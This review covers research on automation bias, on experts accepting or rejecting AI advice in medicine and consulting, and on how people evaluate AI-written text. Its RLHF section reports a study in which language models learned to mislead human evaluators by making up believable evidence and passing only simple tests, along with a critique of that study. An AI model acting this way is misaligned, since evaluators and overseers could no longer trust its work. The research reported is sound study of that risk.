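*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree, so its results are only a rough guide to practising doctors. Each student worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system, and every scenario included one drug that was unsafe for the patient. The students missed it 49% of the time without alerts and 8% of the time with correct ones. In some scenarios, the system failed to flag the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead. The students then missed the unsafe drug 78% of the time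 (an omission error) and left out the safe one 64% of the time (a commission error). Without alerts, they left out the safe drug only 7% of the time.

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Many evidently didn't check, or checked and still followed the alert. The false alert may also have contributed to the omission errors, since a student who thought they had found the problem had less reason to keep looking.

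The gains and losses give a rough idea of how accurate a system must be to help overall. In the ECG experiment, advice would produce more correct readings than no advice if it were right in more than about 38% of cases. For the GPs assessing skin lesions, the threshold is about 60% to 65%. These figures assume that people trust a poor system as much as a good one and that all errors matter equally.

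### Cancers that a real AI missed

Researchers can also use the mistakes a real system makes instead of inventing them. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 sets of mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them, missing 14 cancers and marking suspicious areas on 14 normal cases.

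Readers working alone found a median of 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, or ten. With the AI, the median fell to 39%, or five to six. This is strong evidence of omission errors among experienced professionals.

Readers correctly cleared more of the normal cases that the AI had falsely flagged when they used the AI (39%) than when they read alone (21%). One possible reason is that the AI showed a score with each mark, starting from 10 out of 100, so a low score could reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal case with three marks, scored from 10 to 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious on their own, but only two did so with the AI.

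In both kinds of case, the readers raised fewer alarms in the second round. Nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, so some of the fall in sensitivity could reflect a general change in how cautious the readers were. The eye-tracking results are some evidence against this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues found changes in the readers' eye movements only where the AI was wrong. But the changes were small. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it.

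False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced radiologists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, the inexperienced radiologists rated them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced radiologists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

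### From experiments to daily practice

Experiments usually include far more wrong advice than a good clinical system would give. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' test cases, in half the cases given to Qazi and colleagues' treatment group and in 47% of Taib and colleagues' set. Frequent errors increase the total harm, but they don't necessarily make people more likely to accept each one. Goddard cites research in which people monitored automation less carefully when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. A radiologist who encounters one AI error a month may therefore miss a larger share of errors than a participant who encounters one in every three cases.

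Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones, depending on how the researchers write them. Doctors working from written cases can't re-examine the patient or wait to see how the illness develops, and they know a mistake will harm nobody. These trials therefore show that wrong advice can cause trained professionals to make errors, but not how often it does so in a clinic.

Lindow and colleagues offer some direct evidence from a system in routine use. They examined all the ECGs recorded over six months in 2016 at 31 primary care centres in one Swedish region. The software diagnosed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two abnormal heart rhythms, in 988 patients, and specialists later judged 89 of these diagnoses (9%) to be wrong.

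| What happened to the 89 wrong diagnoses | Patients |
|---|---|
| Primary care physician corrected the diagnosis | 41 |
| Primary care physician accepted the diagnosis | 36 |
| No physician's reading found in the records | 12 |

When the records included the physician's reading of the ECG, the physician had accepted the wrong diagnosis in 47% of cases. Twelve patients started unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting but can cause bleeding. None had a recorded major bleed, and five later received the correct diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. In all nine cases where the physician asked a cardiologist to look at the ECG, the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis.

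An acceptance rate of nearly half the errors is high, but these 36 patients were only 3.6% of those with a computer diagnosis of either rhythm. Two earlier hospital studies cited by Lindow and colleagues found that physicians left 24% and 15% of similar errors uncorrected. According to *Black Box Warning*, errors in the first hospital study led to unnecessary treatment in 10% of cases.

These figures don't measure how many errors the software caused. Some of the ECGs were difficult, and primary care physicians might have misread them without it. The Swedish study also covered only ECGs that the software had labelled abnormal in these two ways, so it can't show how often physicians overlooked a case because the software had missed it.

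Radiologists don't accept everything a deployed system reports. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays in clinical use, AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists did with its help. Those radiologists could also look at a side view of the chest, which the AI did not analyse.

Large trials of real screening show whether a system helps overall, though they don't count individual negative consultations. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or the standard reading by two people. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. If readers with AI had also overlooked many cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have come to light before the women's next screening. The rate of these cancers was slightly lower with AI (1.55 per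 1,000 compared with 1.76), a difference that could be due to chance. Some readers may still have missed cancers because the AI did, but any cancers missed this way did not outweigh the extra ones found.

Other deployed systems have done less well. An earlier generation of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms became common in the United States, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit, according to breast radiologist Pesapane in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. Pesapane partly blames how radiologists worked with the software.

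AI tools used in hospitals can also have high error rates. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The evaluation didn't measure how clinicians responded to the model, so it can't show how many of the missed patients they would have recognised sooner without it.

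## When experts reject correct advice

Experts also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice, and these can be more common than mistakes from following wrong advice. In Goddard's experiment, GPs switched from a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases and kept a wrong prescription after seeing the right one in about 22%.

Rejecting correct advice is easier to miss than following wrong advice, because there is no faulty recommendation for an investigator to find. When a doctor rejects correct advice from an AI, the patient gets the same wrong diagnosis they would have received without it, and the system appears to have worked. Measuring these missed improvements requires knowing how often the AI was right when the expert was wrong.

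People can come to reject an AI's advice after seeing it make a mistake, but they can also do so without seeing one. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave online participants a series of personal finance decisions. In the group that received AI advice on every decision, the advice was always appropriate, and nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right. Participants who considered themselves experts, though they were not finance professionals, still accepted less of the advice as the session went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgement.

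### Missed corrections in Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and the early signs of cancer are hard to spot. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of the condition with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The table compares their answers in 1,034 cases.

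| AI's advice | Answer without AI | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 86 | 154 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists gave a wrong answer 165 times when the AI was right. Roser and colleagues report this as 16% of all decisions, but it is 19% of the 880 decisions in which the AI was right. The failure rate was much higher when the endoscopists had a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected. They fixed only 86 of these 240 answers (36%) and missed the other 154. They also lost 20 right answers after wrong advice (negative consultations), so missed corrections were nearly eight times as common.

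The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69% without the AI to 74% with it, but the AI alone was right 85% of the time. Roser and colleagues suggest that blindly trusting the AI would have added about 16% more correct assessments. The net gain would have been about 11 percentage points, because the endoscopists would also have lost the 55 correct answers they gave despite wrong advice.

Some of the 165 errors may not have been deliberate rejections. In 11 of them, the endoscopist changed a right answer to a wrong one although the AI was right, which may just reflect variation between viewings. The AI's highlighting also flickered in some videos, and 82% of successful corrections came when the highlighting was stable. In interviews, endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

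| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 71% | 68% |
| Accuracy with AI | 74% | 75% |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right answers lost after wrong advice | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

The experts corrected a smaller share of their errors than the non-experts did and were no better at resisting wrong advice, so their small advantage disappeared once everyone had the AI. The difference in corrections could be due to chance. Roser and colleagues also report that experts were significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the advice was correct too, but this result rests on five such changes by experts and six by non-experts. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the paper lists four experts and 18 non-experts, but its totals fit six and 16, at 47 videos per person.

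### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists make good use of an accurate AI. The paper's first version covered 180 professional radiologists, and the 2026 version covers 227. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both.

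The researchers used three designs. In the first, each radiologist read different cases under each of the four conditions. In the second, they read the same cases under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In the third, they read every case without the AI and then with it. The researchers averaged the judgements of five experienced chest specialists to get the reference answer, since most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

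On the two main categories of abnormality, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists (almost two-thirds in the 2023 version). Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their average error did not fall significantly, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%, so they had useful information to add. A statistical combination of their unaided estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

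On average, radiologists did no better or worse with the AI, because gains on some cases offset losses on others. They did better when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also did better on cases where they had been unsure, and worse where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

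Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two mistakes, which they describe with a formula much like the one Rastogi and colleagues used:

final odds = (odds from the AI's evidence)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88

Someone who combined the information correctly would have exponents of 1 and would count only what the AI's prediction added to their own reading. The radiologists' first mistake was to give the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, which wasted some of the benefit of the advice. This mistake can't explain why the AI sometimes made them less accurate, because a person who moves only part of the way toward the best estimate still ends up closer to it.

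The second mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, this prediction multiplies the odds of an abnormality by about 3.9. But the AI may be responding to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already noticed and included in an estimate of 20%. If the prediction adds nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 20%, but with the exponents above, the radiologist moves to about 30%. A person can therefore underweight an AI in general and still move too far towards it in a particular case.

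To test this account, the researchers compared the AI's evidence taken alone with what it added to each radiologist's reading.

| The AI's evidence taken alone | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is no stronger than what it adds | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Points the right way but is stronger than what it adds | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

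The large gain in a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest, as the account predicts. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers could not observe what each radiologist saw in an X-ray and had to infer it from the probabilities the radiologist reported without AI. They also did not preregister this part of the analysis. The formula describes the radiologists' behaviour but does not explain it. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works.

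If radiologists combine their own judgment with AI predictions this poorly, it may be better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the AI alone or a radiologist alone should decide most cases. For airspace opacity, a common finding, a radiologist would take part in about half the cases even if missing an opacity were extremely harmful. The radiologist would usually work without the AI's prediction. If radiologists used the predictions correctly, it would be best to send many more cases to a radiologist with AI.

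### What later analyses found

Several later papers study the same radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined 140 of them across 15 findings. AI assistance improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others', and neither experience nor unaided skill reliably predicted which. Radiologists benefited less when the AI's error was larger.

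Unusually poor first readings tend to improve the next time even without help, which affects the pathology experiment. Yu and colleagues also guarded against this problem. When they measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weak readers seemed to benefit most, but the apparent relationship disappeared when they used separate cases.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, included all 227 radiologists and counted yes-or-no answers across the 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it, again a very small average gain, though on a different measure. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. A match one standard deviation closer went with about half a percentage point of extra improvement, though the result was not significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

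The exact formula is less certain. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 lay participants to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after an AI indicated which answer was more likely. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm belief. A formula like the radiologists' predicts the largest changes among people who are unsure, and two other models fitted the data better. The AI gave only a verdict, not a probability, so radiologists may still behave as the original formula describes.

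### Dermatologists, art and chess

Liu reanalysed public data from five experiments, two of which had nearly the same structure. In both, participants made 24 judgements and could revise each one after seeing an AI's advice, which was right 19 times and wrong five times. In one, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*). In the other, lay participants made judgements about art (Küper and Krämer, *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*).

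| | Dermatologists (223) | Lay participants judging art (244) |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers kept after wrong advice | 85% | 67% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 10% | 31% |
| Accuracy on the five wrong-advice cases, before advice | 51% | 51% |
| Accuracy on the same cases, after advice | 44% | 34% |

The original dermatology paper gives almost the same rates, with Küper and colleagues reporting 86% and 10%. The dermatologists mainly changed their minds less often than the lay participants, which can make them look like more careful judges. They abandoned 15% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected 10% of their wrong answers after right advice, compared with 33% and 31% for the lay participants. Neither group was more likely to switch when the advice was right, although the right and wrong advice concerned different images, which may have differed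 in difficulty.

The dermatologists started with the right answer about half the time on the five images with wrong advice. If they did equally well on the other 19, a rough calculation suggests that each kept about eight wrong answers that the advice would have corrected, and gave up an average of less than 0.5 right answers. If they started with the right answer on 75% of those 19 images, each still missed about four corrections.

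Such reluctance can help if an AI gets worse. In the chess data, 100 participants chose moves with AI advice, and for one group the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. This group chose a good move 70% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no similar drop, so the loss came from how they used the AI. Anyone who ignored the AI throughout would have avoided the drop but missed its help in the first 20 trials.

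### Why resisting all advice looks safe

Suppose three doctors are each right in 70% of cases alone, and use an AI that is right in 90 cases out of 100. The first ignores the AI, the second always accepts its answer, and the third usually accepts good advice and often resists bad advice. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, their results might look like this:

| Right answers | 10 cases with wrong advice | 90 cases with right advice | All 100 cases |
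|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Accepts all advice | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Judges the advice | 5 | 88 | 93 |

The first doctor would score highest on a test made only of wrong advice, despite making the most errors in practice. Rejecting advice can never lower a score on such a test, because all the advice is wrong. Training or an interface that only discouraged people from using the AI would also appear to work. Liu therefore recommends reporting how people perform with right advice as well as with wrong advice.

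In the art data, participants who scored higher on the wrong-advice cases tended to score lower on the right-advice cases (correlation −0.42). This trade-off was weaker among dermatologists.

Lay participants in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment also lost accuracy by overriding the AI. Their overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in 62% to 67% of trials, depending on the display, whereas accepting all the advice would have been correct in 75%.

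### Disagreement in hospital records

In ordinary practice, it is often unclear whether rejected advice was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking it less carefully.

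The 30% rejection rate is not necessarily too high. The researchers cite pooled results in which similar systems detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If 15% of scans show a clot, nearly half of such a system's positive findings would be false, and radiologists who rejected only 30% of them would accept many false alarms. With a more accurate system, the rejected 30% could include many real clots.

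Follow-up scans provide only limited help in showing who was right. Of the patients whose first scan had AI analysis, 3.8% returned for another within 30 days. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved a real clot.

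## Judging AI-written text, analysis and arguments

A report, a treatment plan or a conversation contains no single value that an evaluator can compare with their own answer. Two good market analyses may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad one may consist mostly of true statements. Researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for this kind of output because they can't measure the distance between a person's draft and the AI's.

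Evaluators of AI-written text have to judge both the writing and the claims, and the two judgements are easy to confuse. A reader can tell from the page alone whether the text is clear, well organised and persuasive, but usually has to go to the sources to judge whether the claims are true, whether the conclusion follows and whether anything important is missing.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that fabricated answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones. Their review, mostly of studies with lay participants, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking, so it is often unclear why a participant accepted a false claim.

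### The cost of checking

Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims, two of them wrong, and a reader has time to check ten at random. The reader has a 44% chance of finding at least one error and a 6% chance of finding both. Checking all 40 claims would find both, but could take as long as writing the report. It would also miss any important fact the report leaves out.

An AI draft saves time only if reading, checking and repairing it takes less time than doing the work. Suppose an analysis takes an hour to write, and an AI draft takes 5 minutes to read and 35 to check. Suppose also that 30% of drafts have to be redone from scratch, which takes the full hour. An evaluator who checks every draft then spends an average of 58 minutes per analysis and saves only two. An evaluator who skips the check saves 55 minutes each time but passes on a bad analysis 30% of the time.

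Some claims are much easier to check than others. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that source citations make checking easier, whereas explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. People sometimes skip even easy checks. Lawyers in several jurisdictions have filed AI-written documents with fabricated citations that they could have caught by looking them up.

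### Consultants who recommended the wrong brand

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 involving 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Consultants who had GPT-4 worked faster, and graders scored their answers about 30% higher than those of consultants without it.

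The other 373 received a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to advise a chief executive on which of three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a guide to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
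| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Averaged over the two AI groups, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by about 19 percentage points. This appears in the published abstract as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the relative fall was about 23%, and the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 16% to 35%. Because one group worked without AI, the experiment could measure the harm directly, unlike the trial that planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses. The prompting guide may have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

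This case shows why checking individual claims isn't enough. A consultant could have confirmed every figure in a draft against the spreadsheet and still recommended the wrong brand, because the mistake was in what the draft left out. Finding the omission required reading the interviews closely, which was much of the original work.

Other consultants and business students, who did not know the right answer, graded the advice for coherence. They gave higher scores to advice written with AI whether its recommendation was right or wrong. Adding the estimated effect of AI to the unaided average puts wrong advice written with AI at roughly 7 out of 10, compared with an average of 6.0 for correct advice written without AI. A manager who treated coherence as a sign of accuracy would therefore have tended to prefer the wrong advice. The graders rated only coherence, so we don't know whether they would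 have believed the wrong advice.

The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the 2026 journal article reports the same results. A newer model might find the clues in the interviews. Even for GPT-4, the 19-point loss doesn't show how often consultants would be misled in ordinary work, because the researchers tested and revised the case until the model would get it wrong.

### Models trained to win approval

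Fluent errors may also come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters reward answers that merely look right, the model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

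Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The researchers tried two sources of ratings for the question-answering model. The table shows the results before and after training.

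| | Answers, trained on ratings of similar answers | Answers, trained on general chatbot ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that people judged correct | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

Training the models on ratings of similar answers hardly changed their actual accuracy, but afterwards the freelancers judging their answers did worse than random guessing between the two possible answers to each question. The freelancers had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes' reading. They could look for evidence but couldn't read everything, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument.

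Training also lowered error salience without removing the errors. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued more consistently and made up more believable evidence.

The students could run the programs and write their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and still made more mistakes in judging them. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote but failed the benchmark's more thorough ones. The researchers had noticed in a pilot that people mostly write simple tests, so they trained the model to pass the two simplest tests, which were much like the ones its evaluators would use.

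Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training. The question-answering model received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The model that predicted ratings received no passage, so it could not reward accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

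The rerun covered only the version with general chatbot ratings and did not repeat the human evaluations. With the shortened passages restored but the newer model kept, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as predicted ratings rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but perhaps not all of the original result. The programming test had a milder version of the same problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short.

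This criticism casts doubt on how often normal training produces misleading models, though Chandna and colleagues still consider this a plausible risk. It does not undermine the finding about evaluators. The question-answering model had little chance to become more accurate, so training mainly improved its arguments, and people then accepted about 24 percentage points more of its wrong answers.

### Advisers that were always wrong

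Newer models can also make wrong answers convincing, at least to lay people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

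| Final question | Learned the right answer after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61% is hard to defend as good judgement. An adviser that has been wrong all four times has an estimated accuracy of 17% under the Bayesian formula used earlier for a system's track record, so participants should have kept even a weak answer of their own. But without feedback, participants had little evidence that the adviser had been wrong, and those who were unsure had little reason to prefer their own answer. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

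The bottom row is more informative about the power of argument. These participants had been about 95% sure of a correct answer, yet many gave it up after a conversation of at most five minutes. When the AI stated the wrong answer without any argument, only 16% to 19% of participants without feedback adopted it.

Prior knowledge gave participants some protection against false arguments. Across the four experiments, participants who were 50% confident in their first answer were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Professionals should therefore resist false arguments better within their own expertise, but they may consult an AI precisely when they are unsure. They may also not learn for months, if ever, whether its advice was right.

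The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave participants feedback after every conversation. Participants ended up agreeing with the adviser 83% of the time when it was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human. These figures include conversations in which the adviser and participant agreed from the start. When they started out disagreeing in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for humans.

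The study by Jones and colleagues doesn't show that people trust a machine more than a person who gives the same advice. The human advisers were other lay participants who had to defend an assigned answer, often against their own view, while GPT-5 knew more and wrote messages about four times as long. The study did not label the advisers, but 94% of the participants advised by GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, while those advised by a person guessed at roughly chance level.

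In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded participants of true answers 65% of the time and false ones 33% of the time, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Participants may have inferred that an answer was false when a person argued for it clumsily, whereas GPT-5 could argue well for either side. The experiment was too small to establish that the two kinds of adviser differed in this way.

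### Rating text without knowing who wrote it

Hiding the author's identity prevents raters' opinions of AI from influencing their ratings. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) concealed who wrote treatment plans for people who are distressed by imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. Each plan listed ten situations for a patient to practise facing, from easier to harder. GPT-5 wrote 72 plans for fictitious patients and specialist clinicians wrote 18. Three other specialists rated all the plans, believing that trainees had written them.

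The raters gave GPT-5's plans an average of 4.66 out of 5 for overall quality and the specialists' plans 4.61. They rated the specialists' plans slightly higher for covering the full range of difficulty (4.54 vs. 4.39). The ratings left little room for a large difference, because at least 95% of them on every scale were 4 or 5.

Of the 43 optional comments, 30 were about a plan being too hard or too easy for the particular patient, a concern that the rating scales did not cover. GPT-5 wrote 80% of the plans and received 13 of the 14 comments about plans being too hard. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that it was worse than the specialists at adjusting the difficulty, but if the 14 comments had been spread at random, there would still be about a 20% chance of at least 13 falling on its plans.

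The researchers then revealed that AI had written some of the plans and showed each rater 18 pairs, each with a GPT-5 plan and a specialist's plan for the same patient. The raters correctly identified the AI's plan in 17 of 54 comparisons (31%), significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. The three raters were right 10, 6 and 1 times out of 18.

The rater who was right only once probably wasn't guessing. This person may have noticed a consistent difference between the plans but attributed it to the wrong author. But GPT-5's plan always appeared at the top of the screen, so a habit of choosing the lower plan would have produced the same score. The other raters were right in 16 of 36 comparisons, which is consistent with guessing.

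In a similar earlier study of plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder, raters identified GPT-4's plans 67% to 94% of the time and preferred the experts' plans on most measures. Better models may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different patients, raters and disorders.

Blinded ratings don't show how clinicians would treat a plan they knew came from an AI. To find that out, researchers can give different raters the same text under different labels. Suppose the average ratings came out like this:

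| | Labelled as a colleague's work | Labelled as AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a colleague | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Written by AI | 4.5 | 4.1 |

If every text carried its true label, the colleague's work would score 4.6 and the AI's 4.1. The label would account for 0.4 points of that gap and the texts themselves for 0.1. Blinded ratings would show only the 0.1-point difference, which matters for deciding whether the AI writes well enough. The label's effect matters for predicting how staff will respond to drafts they know the AI wrote.

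Du and colleagues' experiment came close to this test. Teachers gave the same paper lower marks when a detection report said AI had written most of it. Part of that drop may have been a penalty for using AI, so the result is a poor guide to how professionals judge drafts in workplaces that allow AI use.

### When experts disagree

Researchers can say that an evaluator relied too much on an AI only if they know the AI was wrong. Wen and colleagues and Jones and colleagues used questions with known answers, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote their business case around one correct recommendation. Much professional writing, including treatment plans, cannot be checked against a known correct answer.

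The specialists who rated the treatment plans disagreed about which ones fell short on safety. Of the 90 plans, 26 received less than full marks for safety from at least one rater, but only one of those received less than full marks from a second. If each rater had given 10% of the plans a lower mark at random, about two or three plans would have received lower marks from more than one rater. The published measure of agreement on safety was still almost perfect (0.975), because 90% of the ratings were full marks (5). When one specialist accepts an AI's plan and another marks it down, we can't tell from these ratings whether the first was too lenient or the second too strict.

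Agreement among evaluators doesn't prove that they are right. The students who judged programs agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.63) more than with the benchmark's verdict (0.49). They tended to use the same simple tests, so asking several of them could have confirmed a shared mistake.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a definite error in a text, as the trial of ChatGPT's diagnoses did. But this method only tests whether evaluators catch that error, not how well they judge the rest of the text.

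## AI advice compared with colleagues and conventional resources

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) objected to the trial that planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses. They argued that a fall in accuracy can't by itself show a bias specific to automation, because wrong information from a colleague also misleads people.

The problem may not be specific to AI, because familiar sources also mislead experts, including the physicians in Goddard's review who looked up answers for themselves. If experts accept wrong advice more readily from AI than from other sources, something about AI makes them less careful. Otherwise, the problem is how they check advice in general.

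Experiments can separate these possibilities by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. The clearest tests use tasks in which people can work out the right answer for themselves, so neither source's opinion should matter. In other tasks, it is reasonable to give more weight to a source that is usually more accurate.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran such a test with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the proposed mark was too harsh and should have been 8. For the rest, only one was correct, so it was too lenient and should have been 2. The researchers randomly attributed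 the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and the teachers then gave their own marks.

The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the deserved mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off in either case.

| Average error, in points | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
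| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

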